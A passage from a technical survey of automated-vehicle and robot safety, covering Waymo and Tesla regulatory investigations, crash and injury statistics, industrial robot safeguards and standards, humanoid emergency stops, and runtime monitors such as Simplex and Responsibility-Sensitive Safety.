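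Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Waymo's comparison with human drivers may therefore be accurate but not very reassuring, because the human drivers at this bus stop did poorly.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator's reason that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

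A majority of violations after the fix does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 35 weeks of school. If violations had fallen from three a week to one, there would have been 27 before the fix and 35 after it.

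Waymo's reply makes this explanation less convincing, however. If violations stopped when the citations did, all those after the fix occurred within roughly 16 school weeks. To outnumber the earlier violations, they must have occurred at more than half the weekly rate before the fix. A growing fleet could account for part of that rate, and cars may pass buses without receiving a citation. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a fix that removed most of the problem in November. They are more consistent with several causes, one of which the recall corrected.

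### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. In spring 2026, its cars entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, according to the June recall report described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 systems and later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it.

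California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service.

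CBS News attributes the spring incidents to software that failed to recognise closures. The DMV and Waymo have described what the cars did in November but not what their sensors registered, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected but misinterpreted them. Either way, the three cars ran identical software, so it is unsurprising that they all entered the same closure. Three human drivers might have made the same mistake, especially if they followed each other, but three independent hardware faults at the same place would be extremely unlikely.

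In another Waymo case, on 23 January 2026, a car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) states that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If so, detection and braking may both have worked well, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving even more slowly past a school at drop-off time. That is a question of specification, which cannot be answered from the logs.

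### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. Since 2021, Tesla has moved from cameras combined with radar to cameras alone. It added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into this software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system warned about the cameras only immediately before the impact or not at all. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

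Glare on a clean, working camera is a triggering condition, so these crashes look like functional insufficiencies. Like a memory check for malfunctions, the degradation detector is there to recognise a dangerous state in time for someone to respond. It is harder to build because it must judge from a poor image how much the image leaves out, while a memory check compares stored bits with a known rule.

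On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an *engineering analysis*, in which it gathers technical evidence before closing the case or seeking a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) puts the number of vehicles covered at about 3.2 million and treats the analysis as still open in October. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

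NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows how much of functional safety still applies when the problem is poor visibility rather than a failed part. The regulator asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it begins and how long it then takes to alert the driver, as an analyst would ask about a failed sensor. It also requests the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the software. An analyst could use these counts to calculate something like the diagnostic coverage of a safety mechanism, but the result would depend on which foggy and sunlit scenes Tesla put in its test set, whereas a chip's coverage refers to a list of faults.

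In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of an alert about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. Tesla had until 12 August to reply and could ask for confidential treatment of its answers.

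On the day it sent this letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into 695,000 Teslas that braked unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA saw little demonstrated hazard. Reducing false braking can mean missing more real vehicles, and NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off in the letter.

### People who stop robotaxis with traffic cones

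In July 2023, activists in San Francisco opposed to the expansion of robotaxis began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars, a practice Waymo called vandalism. The cars stopped with their hazard lights on and stayed there until somebody removed the cone or the company intervened.

No part of the car had malfunctioned. The sensors correctly detected the object on the bonnet, and stopping was a defensible response to an unexplained object there. The activists wanted the car to stop, and they had found an input for which stopping was the safe response.

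Makers could design the cars to ignore a cone on the bonnet, but they would have to be sure that the cars still stopped for a person lying there. Remote staff can look at the camera images and decide. This works for a few cars, but many people placing cones at once could overwhelm the staff.

The cones caused obstruction rather than crashes, so they hardly appear in accident data. None of the crash investigations described above found a manipulated sign or a false sensor signal. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because investigators who do not suspect a printed pattern may not look for one.

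### Disengagements and crash rates

Before robotaxis carried passengers without a driver, the main public record was California's list of *disengagements*, occasions when a test driver took over or the automated system switched itself off. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed 5,328 disengagements from about 1.1 million miles of driving between 2014 and 2016, or one every 210 miles. They used a language-processing program to sort the manufacturers' written explanations and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception, decisions and control.

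This is one of the few attempts to count failures by cause, and it supports the view that learned components were already causing more trouble than broken hardware. But it is an old result about prototypes. Each company chose its own wording and rules for when a driver should take over, so a cautious company would report more disengagements than a careless one. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

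Crash rates are more informative about harm. A peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo employees (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare. At the average American death rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers, so the comparison covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths.

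Waymo's involvement is a reason for caution, but other data also suggest that its cars are safer. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims come from the other people involved, so they depend less on what Waymo chooses to report. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also mentions two independent analyses, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI*, that support the claim that the cars are safer. According to Potter, Waymo now reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injuries, but these are the company's own figures.

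The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is good, but little of it applies to freeways, because the peer-reviewed study compared driving on surface streets and Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only later. The low crash rate is also consistent with the recalls. Cars that illegally pass a hundred school buses without hitting anyone add nothing to the crash rate, although each may have come close to a child. A fleet can have a very good average and still repeat one mistake, which only records of violations and near misses will reveal before somebody gets hurt.

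### Why nobody can count accidents by cause

American recall law makes it difficult to add up these records and compare the harm from malfunctions with the harm from systems that work as designed, because both can count as defects. The law defines a defect as any defect in performance, construction, a component or material, and requires a recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. This definition covers a sticking pedal, an error in assessing a flood and a rule that sends cars past school buses.

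This rule is sensible for the public, because a maker cannot avoid a recall by pointing out that the software worked as programmed. But it means that the word "recall" does not indicate the kind of failure. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the construction-zone recall under the component "software", where a programming slip would also go. The recall form has a separate field for the cause, but it is empty in Waymo's flood and school-bus reports, although the school-bus report explains the cause elsewhere. Another field, the estimated share of vehicles with the defect, can help distinguish a software problem from a worn or badly made part, for which the share is often much lower. Waymo estimates 100%, as expected when all the vehicles run the same software, but a programming error would also give 100%.

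Redaction removes further details from the public record. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped on American motorways, and other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both drivers. Tesla reported a speed of zero and a driver-assistance system that was verifiably engaged. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site Electrek, explains that Tesla withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating area. The cars may have braked for something that was not there, or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill. Readers also cannot tell whether FSD or the older Autopilot was active. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, the continuing search had found three more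 fatal crashes with a system reported as engaged. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing on Waymo's school-bus incidents marks the total as confidential, so outsiders know that most of the incidents came after the fix but not how many there were.

Companies also report their own accidents, sometimes incompletely. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA and later admitted to filing a false report. Tesla reported the fatal FSD crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so that Tesla's automatic reporting system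 receives nothing. The system would therefore miss the worst crashes more often than minor ones. It could also miss malfunctions more often than other failures if the same loss of power caused the crash and stopped the data from being sent.

Sometimes the only evidence that a driving system was engaged is the driver's word. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed this. Drivers have a motive to blame the car.

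Even a complete list of crashes has to be compared with how much the vehicles drove. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the fleet had grown and the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Total miles are also the wrong measure for a failure that depends on the scene. Checking Peña's claim about school buses would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and how often human drivers on the same streets passed one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but the nine crashes in glare, fog and dust need to be divided by the miles driven in those conditions, and a system that fails to recognise poor visibility will not have recorded all of those miles.

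## Accidents and protective measures around robots

A car's driving software has to avoid pedestrians because nobody can fence off a city street. In a factory, engineers can keep people away from a robot or make it stop when someone comes close, and neither measure relies on the program that moves the arm. The main standard for these measures is ISO 10218, whose third edition came out in 2025 with one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that build robots into a workplace.

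### Fences, interlocks and protective stops

The simplest measure is a fence beyond the arm's reach. Its gate has an *interlock*, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Where parts have to pass in and out, a *light curtain* can replace the gate. It sends a row of light beams across the opening, and the robot stops if anything interrupts them. The robot then stays still until somebody resets the system, ideally after checking that nobody is inside.

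EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brakes under control but leaves the power on, which is useful when a worker only needs to load a part. A safety function called *monitored standstill* then checks that the arm stays still. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition gives this function its own section, along with limits on how long and how far a robot may move while stopping.

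The stopping equipment can itself malfunction, so engineers calculate its failure rate in the usual way. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) gives the figures for a Siemens emergency stop. The detection equipment contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5 × 10⁻⁹, and two contactors (heavy switches that disconnect the motors) 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. Engineers don't need a failure rate for the program that plans the arm's movements, which is a great advantage if that program is a neural network.

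The 2011 edition required performance level d for the safety functions of every robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition accepts level b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures, for robots with an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second.

### Sharing a workspace with a robot

A robot without a fence has to stop before a person can reach it. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a laser scanner or another safety sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops if that distance gets too short.

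The required distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the new ISO 10218 partly incorporates. In the version that *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses, it amounts to

required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

The reaction time is how long the system takes to respond, and the stopping time is how long the robot then needs to come to rest. Three allowances account for errors in the robot's position, errors in the sensor's measurements, and any part of the body that gets past the sensor before it responds.

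Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.20 metres for the three allowances, the total is 1.09 metres. More than half of this is the person's own walking, so a faster reaction by the system helps a lot. The table shows how the distance changes with other assumptions:

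| Situation | Required distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.09 m |
| Robot at half speed, with the same deceleration | 0.69 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 seconds | 1.61 m |
| Person running at 3 metres per second | 1.65 m |

A system designed for walking would therefore stop too late for somebody who runs in.

Many systems slow the robot before they stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. As a person moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, the robot's speed falls linearly from normal to zero. If the boundaries are at 2.1 and 1.1 metres, the robot moves at half its normal speed when a person is at 1.6 metres.

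*Learning-augmented robotic automation* describes a system that surrounds each link of a robot arm with a virtual sphere. The system recalculates the radius of each sphere ten times a second, and the spheres grow as the robot speeds up. Interventions lengthened total production time by 11%, a modest increase for protection that does not depend on the quality of the robot's learned skills.

The other approach, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but keeps it gentle. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the energy transferred to a person must stay below a threshold, which depends on the part of the body. If the body acts like a spring with stiffness k and the permitted force is F, the threshold is

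E = F² / (2k)

Suppose the limit for the chest is 140 newtons and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. The permitted energy is then 0.39 joules. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg and an upper body of 40 kg, this allows a speed of about 0.31 metres per second.

The safety of a robot working beside people depends as much on the gripper and its load as on the arm. An arm that is safe beside a worker while it moves sponges may not be safe when it moves knives. The new ISO 10218 therefore drops the term "collaborative robot" and defines a *collaborative application* instead.

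### Why the cause of a movement does not matter

A robot arm may swing towards a worker because a joint sensor has failed, because its vision-language-action model (VLA) directs it to reach for an object that is no longer there, or because somebody has put a printed patch in front of its camera. The separation formula is the same in all these cases because it includes the robot's speed and braking distance but not the reason for its movement. The arm stops if the scanner detects the worker in time and the brakes work.

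Engineers therefore do not have to estimate how often the model will encounter unfamiliar objects or how likely an attack is, two estimates that cause so much trouble for automated cars. The method does not work for cars because the distances are too long. By the same formula, a car at 30 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared would need nearly 18 metres. On a city street, somebody is almost always closer than that, so the car would hardly move. A car therefore has to predict which people will step into the road, and its safety depends on that prediction.

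The protection holds for robots only if the stopping chain is separate from the learned controller. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people so that the robot can run faster when they are far away. This can save time, but an unfamiliar posture or a printed pattern might then make the safety system miss a person. Designers therefore face the difficulty of proving that a detector works in the safety system, the one place where they had avoided it.

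An attacker could also change the safety settings instead of the model, for example by shrinking the protective field from 1.1 metres to 0.1 metres. The scanner and brakes would work correctly, but the robot would stop too late. The 2025 edition requires manufacturers to assess such threats and to add measures such as user authentication and encryption where a threat could affect safety. It also provides for checksums, short codes that reveal a change in the safety settings. The 2011 edition had no cybersecurity requirements.

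### Hazards that remain when the robot stops

A robot arm can still injure people after it stops. A hot casting in its gripper can burn somebody who touches it, and a gripper that opens when it loses power drops whatever it is holding. The 2025 edition has requirements for holding the arm in position after a power failure and for dealing with gravity and stored energy. If the arm has already pinned somebody against a table, stopping it may keep the person trapped.

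A force limit alone may not protect people from sharp objects. A 50-newton push from a flat plate is mild, but a blade concentrates the same force on a tiny area. ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, so an engineer who knows that the robot will carry blades can account for them. This is much harder when a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model picks up whatever a user asks for, because nobody can list its loads in advance.

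The system also cannot react to a person whom the sensor does not detect. A horizontal scanner near the floor measures the distance to people's legs, so it may miss somebody standing on the machine or leaning over it.

### What injury records show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". He confirmed 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot struck or otherwise touched the victim while moving under its own power. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search depended on short descriptions that may not mention a robot.

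At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths give the type of work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. This makes sense, because maintenance workers have to go inside the fence that keeps most people out.

A robot cell, cage or light curtain appears in about a quarter of the descriptions, but Layne did not record whether any victim had bypassed one. A worker can also be hurt without bypassing a guard, by entering through an open gate or getting caught in a cell whose guards never covered the dangerous spot.

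Layne also summarises several detailed investigations. One worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without switching it off. Another accidentally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. A third climbed onto a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine started its next cycle. A fourth was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. All four robots still had power. The standard precaution is *lockout*, in which the worker switches off the power and padlocks the switch before going in.

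The summaries of these four deaths mention no failed part, although a short summary could easily omit a fault. Robots therefore appear to have harmed people while working as designed long before they used learned controllers.

The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. If American factories followed anything like this trend, the risk per robot fell considerably.

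*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also covers less serious injuries. Of the 1,076 claims it identified, 85% involved at most seven days off work. About 42% of the injuries did not come from contact with an object or machine, but from workers straining their backs while lifting parts, slipping, or coming into contact with harmful substances. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. A protective stop could have prevented only some of these injuries.

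Suresh and colleagues label 76% of the claims "collaborative", but they use the label for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, which include a great deal of traditional factory work. The figure is therefore not strong evidence against robots without fences. They could tell for only 486 claims whether the robot was in a cage, and it was caged in 150 of those.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but the figures aren't adjusted for the number of robots or hours worked. The period also ends in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted a lot of factory work.

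*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a smaller study of 77 severe injuries reported to the American workplace regulator OSHA, highlights finger amputations and recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A scanner that measures the distance to a worker's legs does little to protect fingers already beside the gripper.

South Korean statistics list 355 people injured or killed by industrial robots from 2011 to 2020, 29 of whom died, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. About one case in 12 was fatal, compared with one in 1,076 in Ohio. Most of this gap is probably due to differences in which injuries each system records, since a bruise can lead to a claim in Ohio. Of the Korean cases, 53% involved a robot catching or pinching the person, and 34% were collisions.

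### The death in Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a pepper-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes onto pallets. The man, who worked for a robot company, was checking whether the robot's sensor worked when the robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries.

The Asia Business Daily reported that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box. Police soon gave a different account, reported in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). An investigator described the robot as a simple machine without advanced AI, and another official said that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered the robot.

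Police also said early evidence pointed to human error, but they were still looking for technical defects. These reports do not establish whether the sensor responded to the man or to his box, whether it was defective, or whether anybody had opened or disabled a guard.

Each possibility would put the death in a different category. A sensor defect is a malfunction. If the sensor worked but could not distinguish a man from a box, it had a functional insufficiency. If it correctly detected a box, the design had a gap because it did not allow for somebody holding one. Cutting the power to the arm would have prevented the death in every case.

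However, a technician often needs the robot to have power to test it. ISO 10218 therefore specifies a manual mode, in which the robot normally moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second and only while the operator holds a switch. At that speed, a gripper takes two seconds to reach someone half a metre away. The reports do not mention which mode the robot was in.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

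An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, even if a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls it. Wheeled robots are somewhat harder to protect people from, because the dangerous area moves with the robot and a stopped robot may block an escape route. Robots that have to balance pose a more basic problem, because they fall when their power is cut.

The energy in a fall is large compared with the limits for contact. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg humanoid drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, more than 400 times the 0.39 joules in the chest example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the comparison explains why designers do not want a humanoid to collapse beside somebody.

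Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a protective system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two places in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something interrupted the curtain, a safety controller sent a radio signal to the robot, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms |
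| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, more than the cell's shorter side. The estimate appears to use the ordinary radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the permitted maximum of 192 milliseconds, the time rises to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. The robot's movement towards the person would add to this distance.

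Unlike an arm on a fixed base, a humanoid robot cannot always stop faster on command. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first. Braking too hard can also make it fall, so a harder stop may be more dangerous than a gentler one.

The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because 12 trials without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall in about one stop out of five.

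The standstill also fits the existing stop categories poorly. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, but it seems closer to category 2 because the power stays on afterwards. Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1, which both end with the power off. A humanoid could perhaps sit or kneel before its power goes off, but this would take longer and need room.

The larger difficulty is that the safe state now depends on software. In the Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, two contactors with a known failure rate cut the power. The humanoid relies instead on balancing software, and nobody has established how often it fails. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a push that the software cannot handle may make the robot fall during or after the stop. The reason the robot was moving still does not matter, but malfunctions and functional insufficiencies in the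 balancing software both do.

Standards for balancing robots are still in preparation. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards body ISS. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and national standards bodies were commenting on it.

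The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO plans a second part on integrating them into a workplace. The first part excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid under full remote control. It also applies only to workplaces that restrict public access. For robots in homes, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482.

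## Tests of monitors, safety envelopes and redundant sensors

A factory robot's protective stop works regardless of why the arm is moving, and engineers want similar protection for automated cars and mobile robots. In a *doer-checker* design, a learned controller drives while a simpler component, which engineers can verify, monitors it and takes over when necessary. The best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, dates from the 1990s.

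### A learned controller with a simpler one in reserve

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of Simplex. A high-performance controller normally controls the machine and needs no guarantees. A high-assurance controller can keep the machine safe, but may be slow or clumsy. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller if an action would be unsafe. Engineers have to verify only the decision module and the high-assurance controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground using a fixed backup manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

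The system must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so switching 20 metres before an obstacle is too late even if the brakes work perfectly. Switching much earlier is safe, but the learned controller then rarely drives the car. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls designing this switching logic the key challenge. Its method repeatedly calculates all the positions the car could soon reach and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with a position another vehicle could reach.

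Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and let the system choose among them according to the circumstances. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation. The same checker therefore handled both malfunctions and the errors of a learned controller. But the robot's task was to follow a path, so the checker mainly needed the robot's own position and speed, while a car's checker also needs the positions of other road users.

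In traditional Simplex, the backup never returns control once it has taken over. In a car, every false alarm would then end the journey. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after an unsafe action.

### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts, which it calls *ASIL decomposition*. Each part must be able to meet the safety goal by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), all of them inherit the original ASIL. The software company itemis gives the example of an ASIL D requirement split into two ASIL B requirements, and reports that evidence of independence is one of the most common problems in safety audits.

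An uneven split suits learned controllers better. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that developers can treat a learned component as not safety-related if it is sufficiently independent of its monitor, but the monitor must then meet the full original ASIL. Yang and Wang suggest pairing a learned component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor that meets a lower level, such as ASIL B. In a normal split, another element would then also have to meet ASIL B. If that element is the learned component, developers still face the difficulty of showing that a learned component meets an ASIL.

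*ASIL Decomposition* (2013) points out that decomposition concerns systematic failures and is not intended to relax the requirements for random hardware failures. According to ISO (2018), neither the part of the standard on decomposition nor the part on hardware addresses nominal performance. A checker can therefore fully meet ASIL D and still apply the wrong rule, or receive no information about the person it should protect.

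### A safe following distance

A *safety envelope* is a set of limits within which the learned controller may take any action. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known one for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas.

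For one car following another, the formula describes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b_r is the braking it is certain to achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

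Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is moving at 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops after 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

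| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes as prescribed whenever the gap gets too short, will not hit the car in front. The proof holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than assumed. They want regulators to help set such assumptions, because very cautious ones would block traffic. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't always avoid one.

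Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking rates in the example are reversed, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the front car slows first, and the rear car would hit it unless the cars started at least 1.9 metres apart. Their corrected formula covers this case and leaves the 40-metre result unchanged.

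### The check depends on the measured distance

Koopman and colleagues note that RSS "simply assumes that distance is known". If the true gap is 35 metres and the perception software reports 45, the car passes the check even though it is too close. If the software misses the vehicle ahead, there is no gap to check. A memory fault, an unfamiliar vehicle or a printed pattern could each cause these errors, so the cause matters again, unlike with a robot's scanner.

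Errors in speed are hard to detect too. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) tested plausibility checks that compare an object's reported movement with what is physically possible. The checks caught brief speed errors above 2 m/s, but permanent ones reliably only above about 6 m/s. If the front car in the example is moving at 14 m/s and the software constantly reports 20 m/s, the checker accepts a gap of 40 metres when 53 metres are required.

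*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes adding distance to allow for known measurement errors. This is sensible for a sensor that is usually off by a metre, but extra distance cannot make up for an undetected object. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a more elaborate proposal, in which the perception software's confidence estimates help determine which actions are safe. Its weakness is that networks can assign high confidence to their outputs for images unlike anything in their training data.

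A checker needs some information that doesn't come from the learned controller. In the Tempe crash, a Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) check that relied on Uber's perception software would have received the same wrong estimate of Elaine Herzberg's movement.

The car also needs information about the state of the road and its own brakes, because ice, a downhill slope, worn tyres or overheated brakes can each make the assumed braking of 4 m/s² impossible. If the car always allowed for an icy hill, few people would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small segments, such as dry flat roads and icy slopes, each with its own limits. They can then prove the rule for each segment, but the car may still pick the wrong segment.

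### Different sensors and a majority vote

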